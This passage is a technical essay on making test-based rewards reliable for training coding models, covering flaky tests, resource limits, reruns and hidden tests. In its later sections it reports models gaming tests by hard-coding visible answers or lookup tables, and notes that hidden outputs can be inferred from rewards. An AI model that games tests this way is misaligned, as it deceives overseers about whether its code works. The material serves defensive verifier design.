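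Network services are outside the verifier's control. One test for an address-lookup library sent a request to an online map service and failed whenever the answer took more than ten seconds. Li and colleagues avoid such failures in training by recording the service's responses once and replaying them.

Computers round after each floating-point addition, so the order of additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If parallel threads add their results in whichever order they finish, a test for exact equality can pass on one run and fail on the next. This cause is rare, accounting for three of the 161 repairs, and Gruber and colleagues point out that ordinary Python arithmetic always gives the same result.

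Reading a test often doesn't show which of these causes made it flaky. In *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?*, Gültekin, Berndt and colleagues (2026) collected 86 tests of complete applications that had both passed and failed on the same version of the code. The test code and the log together were enough to identify a cause for only 42% of them. They argue that flakiness arises from how the test, the program and the machine interact during a run, and is not a property of the test's code.

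Automatically generated tests have the same problems. Zhang, Shen and colleagues used a tool to generate tests for 36 web services and ran them 100 times on each of two machines. They found flaky tests for 31 of the services on both machines, and the failure rates for several services differed noticeably between the machines. Web services are an especially hard case because they keep data between requests, so a generated suite for a simple function should be more stable.

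### A rare failure in a large suite

Under the strict rule, even very rare failures add up. Suppose a suite has 200 tests and each fails spuriously 0.1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that a correct program passes them all is

$$0.999^{200} \approx 0.819$$

If each of 200 tests independently fails spuriously once in 1,000 runs, a verifier that requires every test to pass will reject correct code in about 18% of runs. With 1,000 such tests, the rate would be 63%. Reducing it to 1% for the 200-test suite would require each test to fail spuriously only about once in 20,000 runs.

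Three of the eight programs in the earlier group of rollouts were correct. With this suite, there is about a 45% chance that at least one of the three loses its reward. Spurious failures also stop some wrong programs from passing, but the verifier still becomes worse at separating correct programs from wrong ones. The failures multiply the acceptance rates for both kinds of program by 0.819, so the earlier example verifier's J would fall from 0.80 to about 0.65.

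Failures are less evenly spread in real suites, where most tests never fail spuriously. A single test that fails spuriously 18% of the time is enough to make a suite fail as often as the invented one. Failures also usually aren't independent. In *Systemic Flakiness*, Parry and Kapfhammer (2025) grouped 810 flaky tests by whether they tended to fail in the same runs. Three quarters of the tests belonged to a cluster, and clusters averaged 13.5 tests. The main shared causes were network faults and unstable external services.

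The 18% figure is too high if tests fail in clusters, even when each test's failure rate stays the same. If the 200 tests formed 20 clusters of ten, and each cluster failed as a unit 0.1% of the time, the verifier would reject correct code in only about 2% of runs. However, a fault that makes many tests fail together can also affect many submissions at once, which harms training more than the same number of scattered errors.

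### What extra memory and processor time change

Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a collection of command-line tasks, didn't match the public leaderboard. As many as 6% of the tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* traces the mismatch to how the company's cluster enforced each task's recommended memory and processor time.

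A container system has two settings for each resource. The *guaranteed allocation* is the amount reserved for a container in advance, and the *hard limit* is the most the container may use. Anthropic's cluster used the recommended value for both. If a task's recommended memory were 2 gigabytes, a program that normally needs 1.8 but briefly needs 2.3 would be killed, even if the machine had plenty of free memory. With a guarantee of 2 gigabytes and a hard limit of 6, it would keep running. The leaderboard's own sandbox provider allowed programs to exceed their allocation temporarily.

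To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommendations to no limit at all. The model, the scaffold and the tasks stayed the same. Three of the settings show the pattern:

| Resources available | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
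| Unlimited | 0.5% | 6 points above the baseline (p < 0.01) |

Extra resources, up to about three times the recommended amount, mainly prevented crashes. They eliminated almost two thirds of the infrastructure errors but barely changed the success rate, because most of the attempts that had crashed were not on track to produce a correct solution. The infrastructure error rate is therefore a poor estimate of how many correct programs lose their reward, and in this experiment it was much too high.

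Between three times the recommendation and no limit, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4, more than fewer crashes could explain. The model was now solving tasks in ways that the tighter limits had ruled out, such as installing large packages or running test suites that need a lot of memory. In one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some models start by installing Python's standard data-science packages. Under tight limits, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the model has written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in tools, which works under tight or loose limits.

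These limits applied while the model was working, so the 6-point gap does not measure grading errors alone. In training, a tight limit would favour a policy that writes code that uses few resources, while a generous one would also reward the use of heavy tools. Either can be a sensible goal, but an unnoticed change in the limit is a problem because the same behaviour then earns a different reward.

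Anthropic recommends specifying guaranteed resources and a hard limit separately for each task, and choosing them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a hard limit of three times the recommended resources met this criterion. The right multiple will vary between benchmarks. On 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, probably because these tasks need fewer resources.

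### Time limits on an overloaded machine

A program that exceeds its memory limit stops running, while one that gets too little processor time only slows down. If the tests have a time limit, this slowdown can cause the verifier to reject correct code. Suppose a correct submission needs 40 seconds for its tests on an idle machine, and the limit is 60 seconds. If other jobs take half of the processor time, the tests need about 80 seconds, so the verifier stops them at 60 and rejects the submission.

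Many tests also set their own time limits, which can be very tight. Gruber and colleagues found a test for a file-sorting tool that failed because it took 201.15 milliseconds against a limit of 200. *Taming Timeout Flakiness* (2024) reports that timeouts caused 70% of the flaky failures in system tests of SAP's HANA database. Raising every limit is a poor remedy because programs that never finish then occupy a machine for longer. By choosing limits better, SAP cut flaky timeouts by 80% and shortened the median limit by 25%.

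In *The Effects of Computational Resources on Flaky Tests*, Silva, Gruber and colleagues (2023) ran the tests of 52 projects 300 times under each of many combinations of processor, memory, disk and network limits. Of the 608 flaky tests that appeared, 283 (46.5%) failed at a significantly different rate when resources were short. One Java test, run on the same code each time, failed in 2 of 300 runs with four processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory. It failed in 80 runs with a tenth of a core and in 18 with half a gigabyte of memory.

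Processor time mattered most in the Java and JavaScript projects, and memory mattered most in the Python ones, although a single Python project accounted for most of the memory failures. Silva and colleagues deliberately chose severe shortages, so the 46.5% doesn't predict how often tests fail on a normal training cluster. Their results do show that a test can look stable on a lightly loaded machine and become flaky when thousands of sandboxes are running.

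An overload like this rarely affects just one rollout. If the verifier grades a group of eight rollouts on the same machine, all eight may time out, and the group then provides no training signal, however good the programs were.

A partial failure is worse. Suppose all eight programs are correct, but five of them run on an overloaded machine and time out. The other three get an advantage of +1.29 and the five get −0.77, only because of where the verifier ran them. With a perfect verifier, this group would have had no effect.

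Some environments return a default value when a request takes too long and don't report an error, so the log contains no timeout to investigate. Auriel W, who worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, describes this problem in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, and suggests as a rule of thumb that if more than 5% of episodes fail because of the environment, the team should repair it before blaming the model. A much lower rate can still do harm if the failures are concentrated in a few groups.

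Gruber and colleagues divided 200 of their test runs into ten blocks of 20. Each block ran without interruption on one machine, with several hours between blocks. For 2,158 tests, the result changed between blocks but never within one. The causes included packages that failed to install, missing permissions and full disks. During such a fault, a verifier could have rejected the same correct submission 20 times in a row.

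## Running tests repeatedly to find flaky tests and decide the reward

A team can rerun tests before or during training. Before training, it grades each task's reference solution several times and removes or repairs the tasks whose results change. This adds a few runs per task. During training, it grades each of the policy's submissions several times and combines the results into one reward. This adds time to every rollout and changes which programs earn a reward.

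### How many runs it takes to see a failure

Suppose a test fails on correct code with probability p, independently on each run. All n runs fail with probability pⁿ, and all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In every other case the results disagree and expose the test as flaky, so the chance of catching it is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

If a flaky test fails with probability p = 5% on each run, three runs will show at least one failure only about 14% of the time, and ten runs 40%. To see at least one failure with 95% probability, we need enough runs n that (1 − p)ⁿ is at most 0.05, which means 59 runs for p = 5% and 299 for p = 1%. For small p, n is approximately 3/p.

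| Chance of failing per run | Caught by 3 runs | Caught by 10 runs | Caught by 100 runs | Runs for a 95% chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 99.8% | almost 100% | 5 |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | almost 100% | 29 |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 99% | 59 |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 10% | 2,995 |

Many real flaky tests fail so rarely that they belong near the bottom of this table. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (Kim, Khoramrokh and colleagues, 2025) ran the tests of Qiskit Terra, the core library of a quantum-computing toolkit, 10,000 times for each of 23 releases, using about 70 years of processor time. It found 62 flaky tests among some 27,000, with a median failure rate of 9 in 10,000 runs. The paper also cites FlakeFlagger, an earlier study with 10,000 runs per project. In that study, ten runs would have found about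 26% of the flaky tests, 100 runs 45%, and 1,000 runs 67%.

Missing one such test does little harm, because it rejects correct code less than once in a thousand runs, but missing many in the same suite does more. The invented suite of 200 tests, each failing once in 1,000 runs, rejects correct code 18% of the time. Three runs of that suite would show a disagreement about 45% of the time and ten runs 86%, so a filter detects a bad suite more easily than it detects any one of the flaky tests in it. But more than half of such suites would pass a three-run filter and go on rejecting 18% of correct submissions.

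### What identical reruns miss

The formula assumes that every run gives the test a fresh chance to fail. If a team repeats the suite on one machine in one order, a test that fails only in a different order or when memory is short will pass every time. A full disk can make a sound test fail on every run. Kim and colleagues, who did not shuffle tests or add load, point out that more repetitions cannot reveal a cause that the procedure never triggers.

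Rafi and colleagues needed a different method to reproduce each type of known flaky test. They shuffled the order of the tests, changed the order in which unordered collections returned their members, or inserted delays. Some tests leave a changed setting or file behind and fail only when they run a second time in the same process, so running them ten times in ten new processes would never expose them.

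A test that fails only on its second run in a process does no harm if the verifier starts a new process for every submission. A test that depends on order is reliable if the verifier always runs the whole suite in the same order, so a filter that shuffles the tests would discard that task unnecessarily. Repeated runs should vary the conditions that will also vary during training, which usually include the machine, its load and the time of day.

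Flaky tests often behave differently on other hardware. Leal, Silva and Teixeira (2026), in *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects*, ran 137 tests that Gruber and colleagues had seen both pass and fail. In 100 runs of each test on their own machines, only 35.8% of the tests both passed and failed again. The sample excluded tests that depended on order or infrastructure, so those causes can't explain the difference. A team that relies on a downloaded list of known flaky tests, or on a filter that somebody else ran, may therefore be wrong about which tests are flaky on its own cluster.

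Leal and colleagues also tried Shaker, which heavily loads the processor and memory while the tests run. One Python test slept for a second and required the measured time to be within 10 milliseconds of that. It passed all 100 runs on an idle machine and failed 6 of 100 under load. Across the whole sample, though, Shaker caught 37.2% of the tests, hardly more than plain reruns. On Android apps it had caught 95%, against 37.5% for reruns. The Python tests that Leal and colleagues could reproduce were flaky mostly because of randomness and network behaviour, which extra load doesn't affect much. Load testing is probably more useful for a training set with much concurrent code, or for a cluster that will be overloaded.

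### Filtering tasks before training

In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li and colleagues ran each reference patch three times, with new random seeds and a new test order each time, and kept a task only if all three results matched. This removed 166 candidate tasks (6.8%) from SWE-Gym and 9.4% of those from SWE-rebench.

These rates are lower bounds on the share of unstable tasks. For example, if every unstable task had failed 20% of the time, three runs would have caught 48% of them, and the other 52% would have stayed in the training set.

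Li and colleagues dealt with the network separately. They froze a copy of every software package when they accepted a task, so later installations get the same files. For tests that contact a web service, they replayed a recorded response only when a request had the same method, address and content as the original, and they excluded the task if no recording matched. Results still varied somewhat in tests that depend on the order in which the file system lists files, and the researchers accepted this variation as noise.

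Other builders of repository tasks use similar filters but differ in what they remove. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark of long-running software development, runs each suite three times and excludes individual tests whose results differ. *SWE-sweep* (2026), which tests whether agents can find and fix bugs by themselves, uses ten runs. It drops any existing project test that fails even once, and drops the whole task if a hidden test ever fails with the reference fix in place.

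*SWE-sweep*'s stricter treatment of hidden tests makes sense because those tests define the task's requirements. If a filter removes the only fail-to-pass test, a submission that changes nothing can pass. If it removes one of several, the task is still usable but accepts some patches that it used to reject. *SWE-sweep* also requires every run to pass, which is safer than requiring only that the runs agree. A test that fails on correct code 95% of the time gives the same result three times in a row 86% of the time, so a check for agreement alone would usually not detect that it is flaky.

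Repeated runs also help to show that an environment works. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the KwaiKAT team trained a coding model. The team accepted an environment only if the test framework found more than 90% of the expected tests and their results were the same across runs. The 90% threshold matters because an environment that never ran the intended tests could still give consistent results. The team used this process to build more than 100,000 environments in 12 programming languages.

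A test's result can also change because of a fault unrelated to the test. *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA* (2026) assumes that an infrastructure fault breaks many tests at once. To label flaky tests in a company's very large test suite, it therefore uses only builds with at least 1,000 tests and a pass rate of at least 99%. A training team could apply a similar rule to runs of the reference solution, but it wouldn't work on the policy's submissions, because a bad patch can also break most of a project's tests.

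### Removing a flaky test or repairing it

Software companies often *quarantine* a flaky test, which means they keep running it but ignore its result until somebody repairs it. In training, a quarantined test no longer rejects any code, whether correct or wrong. Suppose only one test checks whether a cache is safe to use from two threads, and it sometimes fails because it doesn't wait long enough. Quarantining it replaces a random false negative with a persistent false positive, since every submission with an unsafe cache now passes.

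Removing the whole task avoids this but changes the mix of training tasks. Timing, concurrency and network access are common causes of flakiness, so a strict filter will tend to remove tasks that involve them. A policy could then do well on the remaining tasks while getting little training on these important kinds of bugs.

Repairing a flaky test keeps both the task and the check, but it takes more work. *FlakyGuard* (Li, Behrang and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic repair system at Uber that uses a language model to find the cause and rewrite the test. The system first tries to reproduce the failure by running the test alone 1,000 times and then, if necessary, another 1,000 times with its neighbouring tests. Over six months it reproduced 71.6% of 1,115 reported flaky tests and produced fixes for 47.6% of the reproduced ones. Developers accepted about half of the fixes, so fewer than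 one in five reported tests received an accepted fix.

The rejected fixes show why a stable result is a poor measure of a repair. In one case, a test required the program to call a certain function, but the call happened in a background task that sometimes hadn't finished when the test ended. An easy fix was to accept either one call or none, which stops the random failures but also passes a program that never makes the call. A better fix makes the test wait for the background task. Both versions would pass 1,000 runs in a row on correct code, so to tell them apart, the team would also have to run the repaired test on a program that leaves out the call.

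### Predicting flakiness from the test's code

Rerunning tests takes a lot of computing time on large projects. Gültekin and colleagues cite a report from SAP that rerunning flaky failures takes 500 hours of computing a day on the main branch of its HANA database alone. A model that could identify flaky tests from their code would save most of that time, and several published detectors looked almost perfect. One reported an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1. F1 combines the share of flaky tests found with the share of warnings that are correct.

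Much of that success came from how researchers had built the dataset. Its stable examples were repaired versions of its flaky ones, so a model could learn to recognise the repairs. Berndt, Kessel and colleagues (2026) found in *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* that almost every repair in one project added the same line, and that a rule that looked only for that line scored 0.96. Gültekin and colleagues replaced the repaired tests with tests that had passed repeated runs, and evaluated the detectors on projects that were not in the training data. The detectors then did no better than a program that gives every test the same label.

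Language models with no special training for the task did little better. Berndt and colleagues showed three of them, including GPT-4o and Qwen3-Coder-480b, the code of each test and asked whether it was flaky. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best combination of model and prompt scored 0.27 on the dataset with the repaired tests. On FlakeBench, a more realistic dataset where about 3% of tests are flaky, one model with a simple prompt found 53% of the flaky tests. But it also flagged nine stable tests for every flaky one it found, so a filter based on its answers would discard mostly stable tests.

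The cause of flakiness is often outside the test's own code, so newer models may read code better and still miss it. When Berndt and colleagues examined 50 flaky tests by hand, they found some of the causes in helper functions that the tests called. Prediction works better when the cause is visible. Gültekin and colleagues' models found nearly all the flaky tests in FlakeBench, which is restricted to types of flakiness that a reader can usually recognise from the code. So it's reasonable to use a detector to choose which tests to run 100 times instead of three, but its prediction that a test is stable is weak evidence.

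### Combining three verdicts into one reward

Filtering leaves some randomness behind, and a team can reduce its effect by grading each submission more than once. With three runs, the simplest rules accept a submission if any run passes, if at least two pass, or if all three pass. For a program that passes each run with probability a, independently, the chances of acceptance are

$$\text{any: } 1-(1-a)^3 \qquad \text{majority: } 3a^2-2a^3 \qquad \text{all: } a^3$$

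A correct program might pass only 90% of the time because of a flaky test, while a program with a *race*, a bug in which the result depends on which of two threads runs first, might pass 60% of the time.

| Rule | Correct program accepted | Program with a race accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Any of three passes | 99.9% | 93.6% | 6.3 points |
| Majority of three | 97.2% | 64.8% | 32.4 points |
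| All three pass | 72.9% | 21.6% | 51.3 points |

The difference is J for a verifier that is given only these two programs. The any-pass rule almost never rejects the correct program, but it barely distinguishes the correct program from the one with the race. The all-pass rule separates them best, although it rejects the correct program 27% of the time, more often than a single run would.

The ranking reverses if the wrong program fails every time. Every rule then rejects it, so the any-pass rule is best because it accepts the most correct code. Ordinary contest problems are close to this case, because a wrong program prints the same wrong answer on each run. In tasks that involve threads or shared data, a wrong program can pass by luck, so the all-pass rule is the better choice if the tests themselves are reliable.

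Majority voting only decides whether a program passes more often than it fails, so with 101 runs instead of three, it would accept the program with the race about 98% of the time. Another option is to use the average of the three results as the reward. This keeps the expected rewards at 0.9 and 0.6 and makes the rewards less noisy, but it gives the buggy program steady partial credit.

Repeating the tests often adds little time for repository tasks. In Huawei's measurements, running the tests took about 4% of the time of an average attempt, so three full runs would add around 8%. Verifiers can also stop early. Under the majority rule, they need a third run only if the first two disagree, which happens 18% of the time for the correct program above. The slowest test suites are the exception, since three runs of a 15-minute suite could delay a training step.

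All these figures assume independent runs. If the correct program fails only on the 10% of machines that have a full disk, three runs on one machine all give the same result, so every rule accepts the program 90% of the time. The reruns have to be on different machines, and preferably at different times.

### Why rerunning only the failures raises rewards

Developers usually rerun a test only when it fails. SAP, for instance, reruns failing tests three times. Retrying only failures until one passes is equivalent to the any-pass rule, because a retry can turn a failure into a pass but a lucky pass is never rerun.

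Allowing up to two retries raises the acceptance rate of the program with the race from 60% to 93.6%, and that of a worse program from 10% to 27.1%. In a batch with equal numbers of the 90% and 60% programs, the average reward rises from 0.75 to about 0.97 even though the policy hasn't improved. Retries also weaken the training signal for removing the race, because the resulting gain in expected reward falls from 0.30 to 0.06.

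Data from ordinary development have the same limitation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a set of automated software builds of which only 3.2% were rerun, and 67.73% of those changed their outcome. Developers presumably reran the builds whose results they doubted, so the second figure doesn't apply to builds in general and gives little idea of how many passing builds would have failed if rerun. The book recommends storing each retry as a separate check of the same code, so that a pass on the fourth attempt doesn't look like a pass on the first.

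A team can remove the bias by rerunning both passes and failures, or a random sample of both to measure how often each verdict changes. It can also limit retries to runs in which the infrastructure failed before the tests produced a verdict.

### Retrying or dropping infrastructure failures

If a sandbox fails to start, it makes sense to retry the grading up to a fixed limit and drop the rollout only if the grading still fails. There is no test result to overrule, so a retry doesn't favour passing programs. Retrying also takes little compute, because the verifier can save the submission and repeat only the grading. Dropping the rollout also discards the policy's work, which takes about 15 minutes in an average attempt at Huawei. Without a limit on retries, a submission that itself crashes the sandbox could keep a machine busy indefinitely.

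If the verifier drops a rollout, it matters whether it does so before or after the advantages are computed. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), which trains agents that write code to operate simulated apps, removes affected rollouts before computing the advantages. Scoring a failed rollout as 0, computing the advantages, and then *masking* the rollout (leaving its tokens out of the update) would keep its false 0 in the group's average.

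Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are correct, but one loses its sandbox. If the verifier removes that rollout before computing advantages, seven equal rewards remain and every advantage is zero, as it should be. If it masks the rollout afterwards, the lost rollout still counts as a failure in the comparison, and the other seven each get an undeserved advantage of +0.38. *ClawGym II* (2026) also excludes explicit sandbox failures from both the advantages and the update, and *Train What You Deploy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes invalid sessions before comparing the rollouts in a group.

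It is hard to tell whether the policy or the infrastructure caused a failure, because the policy runs arbitrary code and can cause almost any failure that the infrastructure can. *Explore More, Drift Less* scores an attempt as 0 if its own code used up the memory, but drops it if the machine ran out because of a neighbouring attempt. The paper calls this rule a heuristic. If the system wrongly attributes a crash caused by the policy to the infrastructure, it drops a real failure, and the group's results look better than they were. Training then makes ordinary failures less likely but does not penalise these crashes, so they can become relatively more common.

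*SWE-Master* (2026) masks only attempts whose container or server failed, and attributes timeouts to the policy. When an attempt runs out of time or steps, the verifier grades whatever code is there and gives half the normal reward if it passes. *SWE-Master* adopted this rule because about 20% of attempts early in training ran out of time or steps, and 24.3% of those had already fixed the bug without submitting the fix. Scoring all of these unfinished attempts 0 had made training collapse, and masking them would have discarded the correct fixes.

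Nobody knows exactly how much dropping rollouts helps. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, training runs levelled off at a score of about 47 before the server was reliable, and comparable runs later reached 73 to 74. But the improvements made in between included memory limits and automatic repair of crashed processes as well as the rule for dropping rollouts. The training system didn't log how many rollouts it dropped, and nobody repeated the training with those rollouts scored as failures.

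When a team can find the cause of infrastructure failures, fixing it is better than masking them. An audit of early training runs in the KAT-Coder report found that about 16% of attempts had at least one fault caused by the sandbox. The team had first blamed the training algorithm and spent considerable effort adjusting it. Nearly full disks caused timeouts in 6% to 7% of rollouts, and wrongly set system variables corrupted the verdict on another 6% to 7% of samples. After repairs, the overall error rate fell below 2% and training collapsed about a tenth as often. The wrong variables produced false results without an error message, so a rule that retries or drops only recognised infrastructure failures would have kept those rewards.

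### Stable tests that accept wrong code

Every method so far works only if something changes between runs or a fault is visible. Neither happens when the faulty `median` function is tested only on lists of odd length. It passes every run, whether there are three or 3,000, so the any-pass, majority and all-pass rules all give it the full reward.

A filter for flaky tests won't remove that suite either, because the reference solution passes it every time. The filter would also keep a test that runs the code without checking the result, and that test would be among the most stable in the training set.

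## What a test suite cannot tell apart, and what hidden tests change

The faulty `median` function gets the full reward because no test contains a list of even length. Plenty of other programs, right and wrong, would get it too. The *acceptance set* of a test suite T is the set of all programs that pass every test in it:

$$A(T) = \{\,p : p \text{ passes every test in } T\,\}$$

The strict rule treats all the programs in this set as equivalent. (The definition assumes that neither the tests nor the programs are flaky.)

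If we add a test t, a program has to pass the old tests and the new one:

$$A(T \cup \{t\}) = A(T) \cap A(\{t\}) \subseteq A(T)$$

The acceptance set therefore stays the same or shrinks. For a fixed batch of submissions, an extra test cannot raise the false-positive rate or lower the false-negative rate. J rises only if the test removes a larger share of the wrong submissions than of the correct ones.

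### Four programs with the same reward

Suppose a task asks for the second-largest distinct value in a list of integers. The suite has three tests: `[1, 2, 3]` gives 2, `[5, 9]` gives 5, and `[10, 4, 7]` gives 7. All four of these programs pass:

```
def correct(xs):
    return sorted(set(xs))[-2]

def keeps_duplicates(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[-2]

def lookup(xs):
    answers = {(1, 2, 3): 2, (5, 9): 5, (10, 4, 7): 7}
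    return answers.get(tuple(xs), 0)

def lower_median(xs):
    values = sorted(set(xs))
    return values[(len(values) - 1) // 2]
```

`keeps_duplicates` ignores the word "distinct". `lookup` stores the three answers and returns 0 for everything else. `lower_median` returns the middle distinct value, or the lower of the two middle ones. Two more tests separate them:

| Input | Expected | `correct` | `keeps_duplicates` | `lookup` | `lower_median` |
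|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[4, 9, 9]` | 4 | 4 | **9** | **0** | 4 |
| `[1, 2, 3, 4]` | 3 | 3 | 3 | **0** | **2** |

The test with the repeated 9 removes `keeps_duplicates` and `lookup`, and the list of four numbers removes `lower_median`. The variety of the tests matters more than their number. The lower median of two or three distinct values is always the second-largest value, so a thousand more tests with three distinct numbers each would not have removed `lower_median`.

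Only the correct program remains of these four, but the acceptance set still contains infinitely many wrong ones. One of them makes an easy mistake. It tracks the largest and second-largest values as it reads the list, but starts both at 0. It passes all five tests because their numbers are positive, but for `[-5, -2]` it returns 0 instead of −5.

### Same reward, different behaviour

*Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (Ravuri and Amarasinghe, 2025) calls two programs functionally equivalent if they return the same output on every possible input. Earning the same reward is a much weaker relation. If each test has only one right answer, programs that pass the suite return the same outputs on its inputs, but they can differ on any other input. Programs that fail may return different outputs even on the tests. For example, on `[4, 9,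 9]`, `keeps_duplicates` returns 9 and `lookup` returns 0, and neither earns any reward.

Tests alone can establish that two programs are equivalent only if they cover every input. That is feasible for a function of one byte, which has 256 possible inputs, but a function of two 64-bit integers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a function of lists of any length has infinitely many. If a program passes a finite suite for such a function, we can pick an untested input and add a line that returns a wrong answer for that input alone, and the altered program will still pass. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, start from this ambiguity and note that inspecting the code cannot resolve it in general, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. Engineers can still prove particular programs correct by other means.

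Tests can still give statistical evidence. If a program is wrong on a share δ of inputs, and we draw m test inputs independently from the same distribution, the chance that every test misses the error is

$$(1-\delta)^m$$

Whether random tests catch a bug depends heavily on the distribution of their inputs. `keeps_duplicates` is wrong whenever the largest value appears more than once. In random lists of five numbers between 1 and 1,000, this happens about once in 400 lists, so there is a 78% chance that 100 random tests all miss the bug. If the numbers are single digits, it happens in 23% of lists, and the chance that ten tests all miss it is 7%.

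The formula also assumes that nobody chose the program because it passed these tests. Chan and Cotterell give a bound that allows for such a choice. Let p be the probability that a distribution fixed before the tests are drawn assigns to a program. Then, with 95% confidence, every program that passes N random tests is wrong on at most a share (ln(1/p) + 3)/N of inputs. For a program with p of one in a million and 1,000 tests, the bound is about 1.7%. A lookup table with 1,000 arbitrary answers has such a small p that the bound puts no useful limit on its error rate. So passing is good evidence for a program that the model might have written anyway, but not for one fitted to the tests.

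### What hiding the tests adds

A policy that can read the tests can fit a program to them directly. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3-8B, trained with reinforcement learning, that did this on a HumanEval exercise. The two visible tests expected 6 for `[1, 2, 3]` and 14 for `[1, 4, 9]`. The model's program returned those answers for those two lists and 0 for any other list.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger lookup table. Coding agents received 30 large tasks, each with visible tests for single features and hidden tests that combine those features. Asked to write a C compiler, OpenAI's agent Codex ran an existing compiler on the visible test programs and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler that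 passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure chose the table because it compared programs only by their visible score. The experiment did not train a model, but a reward based on the visible tests would also have favoured the table.

Hiding a test doesn't change the acceptance set, so `lookup` would still pass the three original tests. But the policy can no longer copy the expected answers, so it is far less likely to write `lookup`.

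*X-Coder* (2026) reports a review of 700 answers to contest problems by a model trained with reinforcement learning. In 60 of them, the model had hard-coded the sample answers from the problem statement or guessed. Of these, 59 failed the hidden tests, and the remaining one also contained a correct general solution.

Hiding tests does much less to prevent ordinary mistakes, because a policy can write `keeps_duplicates` without having seen any tests. In Zhao and colleagues' database task, agents often wrote separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. One such database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the parts didn't work together in a single query. Such failures were more common than deliberate lookup tables.

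Showing the agents extra tests that combined features narrowed the gap between the two scores from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler. Fewer programs pass a stricter suite, but the agent still has to find a correct one among them.

Hidden tests can also leak through other parts of the environment. *Avalon-M1* (2026) lists faults that its team found in training environments, including test names and reference answers that appeared in feedback, metadata and error messages. Its remedy is to report only whether the submission was correct, the score and the counts.

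### What repeated rewards reveal

The score alone reveals some information about a fixed set of hidden tests. Suppose the three original tests are hidden and the reward is the fraction passed. A program that always returns the same number earns one third if that number is 2, 5 or 7, and 0 if it is 6. The policy can therefore discover the expected outputs without seeing a test. A program that returns 5 for lists of two numbers and 2 for all others earns two thirds. If it also returns 7 whenever a list of three starts with a larger number than it ends with, it earns the full reward without ever computing a second-largest value.

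The strict rule gives 0 to all of these programs except the last, so the policy can't reach that program through a series of rewarded steps. A strict reward has two possible values and carries at most one bit of information, while the fraction of tests passed has eleven possible values when there are ten tests and can carry up to about 3.5 bits.

Organisers of machine-learning competitions have a similar problem, because contestants submit repeatedly and see a score each time. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) treats the submissions as a tree that branches at every possible score. With fewer branches, contestants can learn less about the hidden data. *The Ladder* (2015) proposes a leaderboard that changes only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin. Reinforcement learning can't withhold scores in this way because it needs a reward for every rollout.

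A policy is unlikely to reconstruct a large suite from its rewards. If training visits a task ten times with eight rollouts each, the 80 strict rewards carry at most 80 bits about that task's tests, while the expected outputs of 100 tests could contain thousands. A bad habit that many suites overlook, such as ignoring negative numbers, is probably easier to learn because rewards from thousands of tasks reinforce it.

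### Hidden, held-out and fresh tests

A *held-out test* is invisible to the policy, like a hidden test, but it doesn't affect the reward, because a team uses it only to measure the result. *Fresh tests* affect the reward, and the verifier generates new ones for each round of grading.

| | Policy can read it | Affects the reward | Changes between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible test | Yes | Usually | No |
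| Hidden test | No | Yes | No |
| Held-out test | No | No | No |
| Fresh test | No | Yes | Yes |

If the reward rises during training while the held-out pass rate doesn't, the policy may be exploiting gaps in the rewarded tests. Held-out tests can show this only if they don't have the same gaps. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) withheld a random 30% of the tests, up to ten, for each of 154 contest problems and let coding agents read the rest. None of the hard-coded programs passed the withheld tests on problems with sound tests. But three of Claude Code's programs passed every test using shortcuts that don't work in general, because the withheld tests came from the same poorly varied suite as the visible ones.

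Failing a held-out test doesn't prove that a model cheated either, or even that its program is wrong. Some honest attempts in the same experiment failed one held-out test because they were too slow or missed an unusual case. In Zhang's experiment on MBPP, some rewarded programs passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. When Zhang checked all of these programs for one family of models, only about half were wrong.

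Held-out tests also become less independent if a team uses their scores to choose between training runs. The policy never receives those scores as rewards, but they still influence which model the team keeps.

Drawing new tests each round can turn a persistent error into a random one. `keeps_duplicates` always passes a fixed suite of 100 lists if none has a repeated maximum. If the verifier instead draws 100 new lists of five numbers between 1 and 1,000 each round, the program passes in only 78% of rounds. Its expected reward is then 0.78, against 1 for the correct program, so the expected reward favors the correct program.

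This works only for inputs that the generator can produce. If it only makes lists of three numbers, `lower_median` passes every round. Fresh tests also need an oracle that can supply the answer for any new input. All the rollouts in a group should be run on the same tests, or some will get a higher advantage just because their tests were easier.

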